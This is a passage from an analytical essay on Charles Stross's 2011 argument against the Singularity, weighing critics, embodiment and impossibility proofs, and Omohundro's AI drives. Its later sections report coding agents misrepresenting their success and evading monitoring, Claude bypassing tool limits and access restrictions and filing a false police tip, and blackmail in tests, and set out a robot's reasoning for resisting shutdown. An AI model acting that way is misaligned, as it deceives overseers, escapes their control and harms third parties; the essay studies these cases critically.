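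Anissimov's argument about demand was stronger. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he wrote that "WE want AIs" that try to raise themselves to a higher level, and that if one country shut his side down, it would go to another. The journal compared this to the logic of "crusading totalitarianism". Still, one willing builder is enough to refute the claim that nobody wants such a machine, though not the claim that it is hard to build.

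Alex Knapp, a columnist at *Forbes*, sided with Stross on 23 June. He called Anissimov's opening point "magical thinking" but soon apologised for the phrase, according to Futurismic. He argued that much of human thought remains unexplained, and that engineers can't just work around this problem when nobody can yet quantify the difference between human and machine intelligence. He cited apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots, which can solve problems by logical reasoning although their intelligence differs from ours in kind as well as level.

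People sometimes work around what they don't understand. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Knapp said that nobody understood *human* thought, but a project that doesn't copy people needs to understand, at most, its own method. He also expected our ignorance about intelligence to delay AI for centuries, but he couldn't estimate how long it would take to close a gap he couldn't measure.

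The animals he cites fit Anissimov's case better than his own. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and if octopuses are intelligent in their own way, there is more than one way to be intelligent. But none of these animals matches people across the whole range of mental work, so they don't show that a different kind of intelligence can do so.

Knapp also objected to the second half of Vinge's conditional, with an argument that doesn't depend on the necessity premise. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarized the debate on 28 June. In its account, Knapp held that even an AI at or beyond human level would not be independent, self-motivated or well-rounded enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Computers are excellent at particular kinds of thinking and at helping people think, as in Advanced Chess, in which people play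 with computer assistance.

### Goertzel and Hanson

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered Knapp in the comments under the column. According to IEET's summary, he and Anissimov both held that human-level general intelligence need not work or arise as it does in people.

That is an answer to step 5 of Stross's argument. If there are many ways to build a human-equivalent machine, the problems of copying an evolved body affect only some of them, and P(H) goes up. If P(H) is 50%, the chance of superintelligence in the table is 45% even if the necessity premise is true. But Goertzel's claim does not refute that premise. Someone could accept it and still believe that superintelligence can come only after a machine that equals people, as long as that machine need not resemble them. To refute the premise, a critic has to argue that engineers could skip the stage of rough equality, but the critics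 of 2011 mostly argued that engineers could reach it in another way.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had just published an essay called *The Betterness Explosion*. According to IEET, he argued that "intelligence" is an ill-defined catch-all, much like "betterness", and that this vagueness makes predictions of an intelligence explosion hard to disprove. Stross linked to the essay at the end of his post and told his readers to read it. Stross thought that human-equivalent AI would probably not come, whereas Hanson questioned the explosion that others expected to follow it.

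In *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson (2011) called the post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" and could not tell whether Stross really disagreed with the people he was criticising. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful believers in the Singularity would agree that people who programmed an AI by hand would make it solicitous and leave out human failings where they could. We can infer little from such differences about when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the growth will stay local or how fast the world economy will grow as a result.

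Hanson is right about the dates. Someone in 1850 who knew that a car would need no hay still couldn't have predicted when cars would arrive or how fast they would go. Stross has a partial answer on the speed of improvement, because a machine without motives of its own won't decide to redesign itself. That might slow improvement, but the machine's owners could still tell it to redesign itself.

A reader of Hanson's post then quoted a remark from Stross's own comments, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." Stross said he was only "deathly tired" of enthusiasts who demanded to know to the femtosecond when they could upload themselves into "AI heaven". His disagreement with them therefore looks narrower than the post suggested, much as Hanson had suspected.

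### Birds and aircraft

In his second post, Anissimov pointed out that engineers had not needed to copy a bird to fly, a fish to build a submarine or a horse to build a car, and he saw no reason why intelligence should be different. He was arguing against the view that true intelligence requires an exact copy of a human brain, but he left open whether Stross and Knapp held that view.

Birds prove that heavier-than-air flight is possible, and aircraft fly without feathers or flapping. Brains likewise prove that matter can be intelligent, and anyone who thinks it must be arranged like a brain to be intelligent has to explain why. This is a sound argument that superintelligence is possible without a human-equivalent stage, and so a reason to put the chance of that above zero in the probability formula.

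It doesn't show how far above. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines some four centuries before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If the chance is 3% instead of 30%, the total in the example comes to about 12%, hardly more than the 9% under the necessity premise. Anissimov's examples are also all successes. Nobody has yet built a machine that feeds, repairs and reproduces itself as a mouse does, by copying mice or in any other way.

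Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses flight to argue about timing. In its example, an optimist of the late 1800s thinks the date when engines will match bird muscles in power for their weight matters for forecasting. A sceptic answers that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and that engineers may likewise have to improve their designs a little after each generation of crashes. The sceptic concludes that the date is irrelevant.

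The historical data in the essay support the optimist. The essay explains that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve people just as well, and that brute force makes many problems easier. A crude wing will work if the engine is strong enough, and in AI, computing power would take the place of the engine.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who infers from the brain's complexity that intelligent machines must be far off, but it relies on a single technology that we already know worked. Aircraft inventors also had a great advantage over AI researchers because anyone could see whether a machine had left the ground.

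Anissimov could have drawn a closer parallel to the necessity premise. Aircraft fly higher and faster than any bird and carry far heavier loads, yet nobody has built a bird-equivalent aircraft, which would also have to perch on a twig, feed on insects and reproduce. Engineers surpassed birds in the abilities that passengers and armies would pay for, but never matched them in the rest. If machine intelligence develops the same way, there may never be a human-equivalent stage.

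A defender of the premise can reasonably reply that superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, means outdoing people in practically every field, and aircraft don't outdo birds at practically everything birds do. The history of flight shows that a machine can be far better than an animal at some things without equalling it overall, but it includes no example of a machine that became better at nearly everything that way.

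Stross also used flight as an analogy. In the email interview, he compared questions about self-improving AI to asking in 1901, when people were still debating powered flight, about the prospects for an ornithopter (a machine that flies by flapping its wings) that would eventually lay eggs. He objected that such questions rest on a series of assumptions, each of them invalid or at least unlikely. The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who expects AI to reproduce human traits that it doesn't need. But birds reproduce by laying eggs, and the corresponding ability in a machine is designing its own successor. The intelligence explosion depends on that ability, and developers have an obvious reason to want it.

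### Whether imitating people is the easier way

Another participant in an online discussion of the exchange made an argument that would strengthen Stross's case. This participant wrote that nobody doubts general intelligence is possible without imitating people, but thought that the alternative, a useful approximation of AIXI, would be much harder to achieve than an understanding of human intelligence. AIXI is the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The participant considered it as far from a working mind as an abstract Turing machine with an infinite tape is from a supercomputer with the computing capacity of a brain.

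A second participant replied that this underestimated the theory. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that the participant considered immensely important in both theory and practice.

The objection gives a reason, missing from Stross's post, to think that superintelligence is improbable without a human-equivalent stage. It also changes the necessity premise into a claim that other routes exist, but people will complete the human one first because it is the easiest. Aircraft don't refute this version, because it is about which method comes first and doesn't require copying to be necessary.

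But the comparison covers only two methods. Vinge's favourite route, intelligence amplification, needs neither a full theory of the human mind nor an approximation of AIXI, and a program that learns from a large amount of data may not need them either. If Stross and Knapp were right that people understood little about human intelligence, then understanding it was a slow route too, and a third method could easily get there first.

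### Stross's views since 2011

A week after his first post, Stross called that post "a brief hit and run" and published a sequel, *Federov's Rapture*, which traced the belief in a Singularity partly to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. A reader who shared the sequel online suspected that its argument was guilt by association, and another asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. The origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true, and the sequel adds nothing to the argument about human-equivalent AI.

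Many of Stross's later statements have also been about the believers. In November 2023, he wrote that science-fiction authors are entertainers, not futurists, and that rich men read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Simon Willison reproduced the passage on a blog.

Stross returned to the subject of religion in a 2025 AFP interview, *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross' dark take on Silicon Valley 'religion'*. He described transhumanism, the belief in a Singularity and several related movements as what you get when bright, technologically minded former Christians reinvent religion. He asked, "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" He was working on a story in which distant descendants of humanity fight holy wars over the rules of an AI heaven that nobody has built.

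*August 2026 AI links* (2026), a collection of excerpts, includes a report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk said much the same that week. Vinge's definition is stricter, because it requires that a greater-than-human intelligence has taken over driving progress.

In May 2026, Stross posted on Hacker News as cstross, telling readers never to let anyone call his novel *Accelerando* techno-optimistic or pro-AI. By the end of the book, the human species is extinct except as simulations or memories in something arguably not alive.

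*August 2026 AI links* excerpts his most direct recent statement about the technology, from an essay on why he doesn't use AI in his writing. He sees no reason to credit large language models with sentience, and calls them "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment", with no way to connect the text they manipulate to anything in the real world. He argues that people assume there is a mind behind the text because they evolved to look for intentions behind what they observe. For example, someone who finds lion droppings and notices that the gazelles have stopped coming to the waterhole should assume that lions are nearby.

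The remark about embodiment repeats Stross's 2011 argument, but another part of the essay counts against that argument. Stross writes, correctly, that a thing may do something people do without being a person. In 2011 he had cited the difficulties of creating a conscious machine with a will of its own as reasons to doubt that superintelligence would come. But if a program can do what people do without being a person, it might also do those things better than people can without being one.

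## Whether human intelligence can be had without a human body

Stross's claim that human intelligence emerges from human physiology has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that human minds arose in animals that had bodies to feed and protect, and the strong reading is that nothing without such a body can match a human mind. Hardly anyone disputes the weak reading, but the strong one doesn't follow from it, and only the strong one gives a reason to doubt human-equivalent AI. Human arithmetic also arose in creatures with bodies, probably with some help from their fingers, yet calculators can do arithmetic without such bodies.

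### Growing up in a body

The usual argument for the strong reading, which came up in the discussion under Stross's post, is that a new machine mind would have to learn about the physical world as a baby does. Babies drop things, put them in their mouths and learn by trial and error that the foot they see is their own. If nobody can learn what a cup is without handling cups, a machine will need a body and something like a childhood before it can match an adult.

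The molecular biologist Athena Andreadis makes a more biological argument, mainly against plans to upload people into computers. She argues that a mind develops with one particular brain, which in turn develops with and depends on one particular body, so a mind can't be moved between machines like a program. Stross raised similar worries in a 2011 interview, saying that hormones, the immune system and the brain's non-neuronal cells might all turn out to affect how the brain works.

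This is a good argument against moving an existing person into a computer. It has less force against a machine that was never a person, since such a machine has no earlier body to lose. No single part of the human body seems necessary, either. People born without arms or legs grow up with full human intelligence, and so did Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Keller still had touch, hormones and a brain that had evolved to learn, so her case doesn't show that a mind could do without a body. But if a mind needs a body only to experience the physical world, a robotic or simulated body might be enough.

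### Stross's robot test

Stross said that a household robot able to clean a toilet or hem a pair of jeans would persuade him that human-level machines were close. This is a better test than it sounds, because cleaning a toilet involves problems that people solve with hardly a thought. Toilets differ in shape and colour, and mineral stains look different from dirt. The robot has to clean around the caps that cover the floor bolts without knocking them off. If there are magazines on the tank, it has to move them and put them back rather than throw them away.

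Since 2011, companies such as Google DeepMind have built general-purpose AI models for controlling robots, and carmakers have tried out humanoid robots in their factories. But a production line is far more orderly than a bathroom, because engineers have decided where everything goes.

Language models offer more direct evidence on the argument about babies. Researchers have asked general-purpose language models to plan chores in simulated homes by breaking a task, such as making breakfast, into steps for a simulated body to carry out. Many of the plans made sense, though some included steps the body couldn't perform. Language models don't grow up in bodies, so if knowledge of the physical world came only from acting in it, nearly all the plans should have been nonsense.

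A defender of embodiment can answer that the models learned from text and pictures made by people, who had acquired the knowledge through physical experience. That is probably right, so bodies mattered indirectly. But a machine that can learn from people's experience doesn't need to have the same experience itself.

None of this passes Stross's test, and a body in a simulated home never has to deal with a wet floor. But if intellectual ability had to grow out of physical skill, as the strong reading holds, we would expect robots to have become good at housework before programs without bodies could write software or prove theorems. Such programs already do both, while robots still struggle with housework.

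### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Stross called human-equivalent AI unlikely. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith call it mathematically impossible. Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument, which in shortened form goes like this:

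1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.
5. So AI above the human level is impossible too, and there will be no Singularity.

Step 5 has the same form as Stross's last step. It holds if "human-level" means at least as good as people, but then step 2 has to rule out every other way of building such a machine, including ways not based on the brain.

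"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The philosopher Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. Among other things, a complex system gains and loses parts, its parts change their functions, and outside energy keeps it from settling down. It is also chaotic, like the weather, so a tiny error in measuring its starting state grows into a large error in the forecast.

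Step 3 has a good deal of truth in it, and Simon grants it for the sake of argument. But how good a model has to be depends on its purpose. Mathematicians have no general formula for the paths of several bodies that all attract one another, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, seven million miles away, and changed its course.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They show at most that nobody can model the brain with the mathematics known today. To show that nobody ever could, they would need a proof like Alan Turing's that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. They cite that proof as an example of what they mean by impossibility but offer nothing like it. They say instead that the necessary mathematics would be a bigger advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that leaders in the field have ruled it out. Rapaport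 replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also rejects step 2. He says one system *emulates* another if it does the same thing by the same internal steps, and *simulates* it if it gets the same results by any method. Most AI researchers want only the results. A machine can fall within the range of human ability without copying anyone's brain, and it doesn't have to be perfect, because people aren't. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers don't meet. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

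Landgrebe and Smith also make what Simon calls the coping argument, which doesn't depend on copying the brain. People cope with a world full of complex systems. If the brain were a computer, it could cope only by modelling those systems accurately, and no computer can do that. They conclude that the brain isn't a computer and that human intelligence must come from something computers lack.

Simon's reply depends on what "cope" means. If it means the mastery that accurate models would give us, people don't cope. Nobody knows, for example, whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now. If it means muddling through with rules of thumb, such as packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella, people do cope, but computers can follow rules of thumb too. This reply is stronger than an appeal to future mathematics because it would work even if step 3 were always true.

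They thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. A few months after their book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rapaport himself was unimpressed in 2023, and thought that such programs only appear to understand and would need other methods added to them. But the companies that build chatbots did find the data, and the programs they trained on it converse well enough to make the claim look very weak.

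### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that engineers can't get a machine to think by training it on data. They grant that thinking may be a form of computation, which a machine could in principle do. But they argue that the training task is *intractable*, meaning that as situations become more complicated, the work grows so fast that no realistic computer could finish it.

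"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real company has. Ingenia has as many error-free, unbiased samples of human behaviour as anyone could use in a reasonable time, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, below some fixed length, that chooses a human behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

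Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ the behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* the number of binary digits it takes to describe a situation. The program *A* has to satisfy

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where the bars stand for the number of behaviours in a set. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would pass as human, that a situation takes 10,000 digits, and that the margin is 1/*n*². Random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to succeed 1.000001% of the time. Even then, the learning method itself may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't vanishingly small.

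The proof that even this is too hard works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. The solver receives samples, each a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which.
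2. Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that succeeds at the original task.
3. Give this method the samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
4. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does. With enough repetitions, this answer is almost always right.
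6. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. So Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They add that engineers can't avoid this by building one ability at a time, because combining the abilities would be intractable.

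### Where the proof goes wrong

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong in step 3, where it changes the data. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in the puzzle can come from any source that a fast program can generate. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that the puzzle has no special connection to human cognition. A method could learn very well from people and still fail completely on the puzzle, so the puzzle's difficulty doesn't show that learning from people is hard.

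The proof works if Ingenia's method must learn from *every* such source, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can be expected to do that. Cryptographers, for example, design functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument leads to false conclusions. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", the proof is otherwise unchanged, but its conclusion is that no machine can learn to label ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. A neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The same substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

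These tasks are feasible because the data have structure. Photographs contain edges and objects, and the 2012 network's design suited them. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, people who play chess nearly always follow the rules. A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter, so anyone trying to show that human behaviour is unlearnable has to describe that behaviour and argue from the description.

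One could repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour must contain parts that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and a machine may well be able to learn the procedure if the data include what they wrote down. If something essential is missing, such as a secret key, learning is impossible only because the data are incomplete.

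The reply also undermines the claim that real engineers must have a harder job than Ingenia. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier, but having to learn from arbitrary sources makes it much harder, so the theorem sets no lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has proved human behaviour to be fully learnable, and that engineers may never find a design that suits it as well as the 2012 network suited photographs.

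Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, helped by brains that evolution shaped for the purpose. This gives some reason for optimism, since it shows that such learning is feasible from at least one starting point, though engineers may not find another.

Even a sound proof would only be about imitating people. Most people who try to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads get the answer wrong or give up, so a machine that always got it right would be a poor imitation. A defender can fairly reply that a superintelligence with good social skills ought to predict people at least slightly better than chance, which is all that Ingenia requires. But language models already do this when they predict the next word of human writing. Van Rooij and colleagues expect such success to break down as situations approach real-world complexity, but without the proof this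 is only a prediction.

### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail for a computer to run the copy. It is the only route to a superintelligent *machine* that keeps the human organisation of the mind. It must pass through human equivalence, because a faithful emulation of a healthy adult would be human-equivalent as soon as it worked. Its makers could then run it faster or try to improve it, with the difficulties that Chalmers described.

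In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross calls uploading "not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist", though he expects long theological arguments about it. This is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of his claim about physiology. If a computer could run a person, human intelligence would need only a good enough imitation of whatever the body contributes, not a living body.

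How accurate an emulation must be depends on its purpose. Simon compares brains to hurricanes. Forecasters can't say a day ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer model can still produce a storm that behaves like a hurricane. Similarly, a model might never predict what a particular person would decide in a difficult case, and still have a mind of human ability. Simon's other comparison is with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that musicians used to make music even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

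Any human-level mind is enough for Vinge's argument, though somebody who hopes to survive death by uploading has reason to care whether the upload exactly matches the original mind.

Even an inexact emulation would have to include a great deal of biology. If hormones and the immune system affect thought, its makers would have to model them, and nobody yet knows what else they would need to model. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and programs that don't try to copy one have advanced much faster. Emulation is therefore one route to superintelligence that must pass through human equivalence, but it now looks unlikely to be the first to succeed.

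### If a body were necessary

If Stross is right that a machine without a human body can never have a human mind, such a machine would never know hunger or the fear of falling, and it might miss the point of many jokes. This would rule out a human-like machine but not a superintelligence, which must surpass people's abilities but need not share their inner life. Social skill is the most doubtful case, because people often judge others' feelings by their own. But a midwife who has never given birth can be very good at telling what a woman in labour needs.

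A broader version of the premise is that general ability requires *some* body, because no mind can understand the physical world without acting in it. Superintelligence would then depend on good robots, and developing them might delay it by years. The machine still would not have to pass through human equivalence, since a robot could have wheels, twelve cameras and no sense of smell, and its abilities need not all reach the human level at the same time.

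Only the strongest version of the claim, that broad ability of any kind depends on human physiology, would rule out superintelligent machines. The formal arguments don't support it, since van Rooij and colleagues don't discuss physiology, and Landgrebe and Smith assume without argument that engineers would have to copy the brain. Even this version would not rule out Vinge's favourite route, because people who amplify their own intelligence with computers or biology already have human bodies.

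## Whether anyone would build a machine with goals of its own

Stross also doubted that anybody would pay for a machine with a will of its own. In his post, which CodeProject reproduces with its early comments, he wrote that he didn't want a self-driving car to argue with him about the destination, or a robot housekeeper to spend all its time watching contact sports and music videos. He certainly didn't want an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance.

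Stross was right that customers don't want a machine that pursues goals nobody gave it, such as a robot housekeeper that watches television. But a machine can also set its own smaller goals to reach one its owner gave it, as a car does when it meets a closed bridge and looks for another road. Stross wanted machines that can take hints instead of needing every detail spelled out. Such machines have to set many of these smaller goals, so even an obedient one would decide a great deal for itself.

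### A self fixed on its user

For *Rule 34*, Stross borrowed a design from Karl Schroeder in which a machine projects its sense of identity onto its user. The design is based on a theory that consciousness is a mechanism by which a body models its own internal states. In most people the model is about the person who has it, but brain damage can redirect it, and some patients feel certain that they are dead. A machine whose model was about its user would have no inner self whose needs could compete with the user's.

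Stross thought such a machine might endanger its user by accident, but would be no more likely to attack the user deliberately than you are to shoot yourself in the head. He also thought it no more likely to raise itself to a higher intelligence with different motives than your hand is to detach itself and go off without you.

The medical cases show that an injury can detach a person's sense of self from the body, but they don't show that an engineer could choose where to attach it. Even if the design worked, comparing the machine to a hand would be misleading, because the machine would compare plans. If the user had an incurable disease, a machine that treated the user's needs as its own would have a reason to become a better biologist. Similarly, parents who would die for their children still have reason to keep themselves safe and to learn skills such as first aid, because both help them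 care for their children.

Stross has a partial defence, because he wrote of a higher intelligence with *different* motives. A machine devoted to its user would have good reason to stay devoted. But it could still try to become more intelligent while keeping the same motives, and that is all an intelligence explosion needs. Devotion doesn't guarantee obedience either. A machine that took its user's health as its own might hide the user's cigarettes, as people sometimes hide cigarettes from themselves.

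### Competition and willing builders

Vinge expected competition to overcome any reluctance. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

This explains why people would want more able machines, but not why they would want ones with goals of their own. Vinge connected the two when he discussed a proposal by Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, to keep superhuman machines safe with built-in rules or physical confinement. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He found the safe kind attractive but didn't expect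 builders to stop there. A "willing slave" with a thousand times your abilities could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over, since it would finish an eight-hour day's work in about 29 seconds.

Vinge was too pessimistic about bans. Many countries have restricted research on human embryos for decades, despite its scientific value. Restraint is easier there than with AI, because a country that gives up embryo research doesn't risk losing a war. But the most advanced AI needs huge data centres and chips that very few factories can make, so the major powers could probably enforce a ban if they agreed on one. Vinge's argument is much stronger against a ban by a single country.

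Anissimov, who wanted self-improving machines and was ready to change countries to build them, was just as sure that bans would fail. "Governments are not going to stop us", he wrote, as quoted in The New Atlantis. A reader named Simon commented under Stross's post that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, whatever the consequences. But a few enthusiasts matter little to a forecast, because someone who can afford to build the machine has to want it. AI companies can afford it, and they already use their models to help develop new ones.

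### Omohundro's drives

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine may protect and improve itself even if nobody wants it to. He used "drives" for tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". They need not involve any feelings. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, explains the argument with a chess-playing robot. Its steps are:

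1. An intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its engineers built it.
2. A powerful enough system can consider changing its own software or hardware. A better way of learning would help with the goal from then on, so the system will favour such changes.
3. A change that altered the goal could be disastrous by the standard of the present goal, as when an agent that loves books becomes one that burns them. The system will therefore study itself carefully and make its goals explicit before changing anything.
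4. To weigh conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, it needs a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
5. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function can lose resources for nothing. A self-improving system will look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them where the cost is reasonable.
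6. A system that maximises utility will protect its utility function, protect itself and acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve that way.

Omohundro illustrates the fifth step with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $200, this person will spend $600 to return to the city they started in, and then repeat the circuit.

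The robot has a reason to protect itself even if it has no fear of death. Suppose it values each future game of chess at 1 and expects to play 1,000 more, but its owner is about to switch it off for good. It can try a trick that has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the owner but would lose it the equivalent of five games. The expected gain is 0.1 × 1,000 − 5 = 95 games, so it tries the trick. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this reasoning, though people in some of his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed at him.

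If Omohundro is right, Stross's developers can't get a safe servant just by leaving out self-regard. The goal of playing chess, or of looking after its user, could give a machine a reason to protect itself.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, summarises the argument as the claim that for goal-seeking systems the goals will always justify the means. The main objection is that "always" doesn't follow. The theorem behind the fifth step requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't restrict what they are about. Suppose the robot values obeying its owner's latest instruction above any number of games, and the owner tells it to switch off. The trick then has no benefit, so the robot switches off. It is still maximising utility, and nobody can exploit it.

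Omohundro also assumes that AI systems will become consistent maximisers. A real program may instead have habits from its training that don't add up to one long-term goal. Even a consistent maximiser may have little reason to protect itself if something else can pursue its goal equally well. If a thousand copies of a program are doing the same job, stopping one of them hardly affects the job.

I find the objection convincing against the claim that nearly every advanced system will resist being switched off. It doesn't refute the weaker claim in Omohundro's definition, that the tendencies appear unless somebody counteracts them, because making a machine value obedience in the right way counteracts them. Stross thought developers could get a harmless servant by leaving out the annoying human traits, but they may have to add something too, and then check that it works.

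### What agents have done

Companies now sell *agents*, programs that take a goal from a user and pursue it through many steps, sometimes for hours. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with agents that write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent, assigned to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

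Such an agent pursues the assigned task, or the appearance of having completed it, too single-mindedly. It isn't lazy or wilful in Stross's sense. Severe cases were also rare, which helps to explain why customers keep buying agents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

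The workarounds closely fit a prediction Omohundro made in 2008, that an intelligent system would treat barriers as problems to solve. But he was talking about barriers to self-improvement, while Claude was trying to get data or finish a task. These cases show that a machine can override somebody's restrictions without a motive of its own in Stross's sense, but they don't show a drive to survive or become more intelligent.

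On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one of the forms to the police, with a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Its job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Claude had seen nobody, and it gained nothing from the tip. The case is also a reason not to treat a model's statements about itself as evidence of consciousness, since a model can fluently report a memory it doesn't have.

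Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it investigated the earlier incidents. In July it blamed a faulty test setup that had led Claude to think the internet was simulated. In September it instead blamed biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company's admission that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The later diagnosis relied partly on rerunning the recorded situations to see what the model would do. That is a better way to study motives, but it can't settle whether the model experiences anything.

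Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes a similar distinction between solving a user's task "by unwanted means" and pursuing an "unrelated hidden goal". The article adds that researchers have worried about the first problem for decades. A more powerful model with the same tendencies, told to solve the climate crisis, might consider eliminating the people who cause it.

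Other tests have produced behaviour closer to a machine acting on goals of its own. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. In the company's earlier tests, models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the company later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer behave this way.

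If that diagnosis is right, the models were imitating a character instead of working out, as Omohundro's robot does, that they could achieve nothing once switched off. That would make self-preservation less inevitable than Omohundro thought. But it would weaken Stross's claim about demand, which assumes that developers choose a machine's traits one by one and leave out those they dislike. Developers who train a model on human writing get many traits they didn't choose, some of them probably from science fiction, and have to remove the unwanted ones afterwards.

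### Learning to please the grader

Training can also give a machine a goal that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

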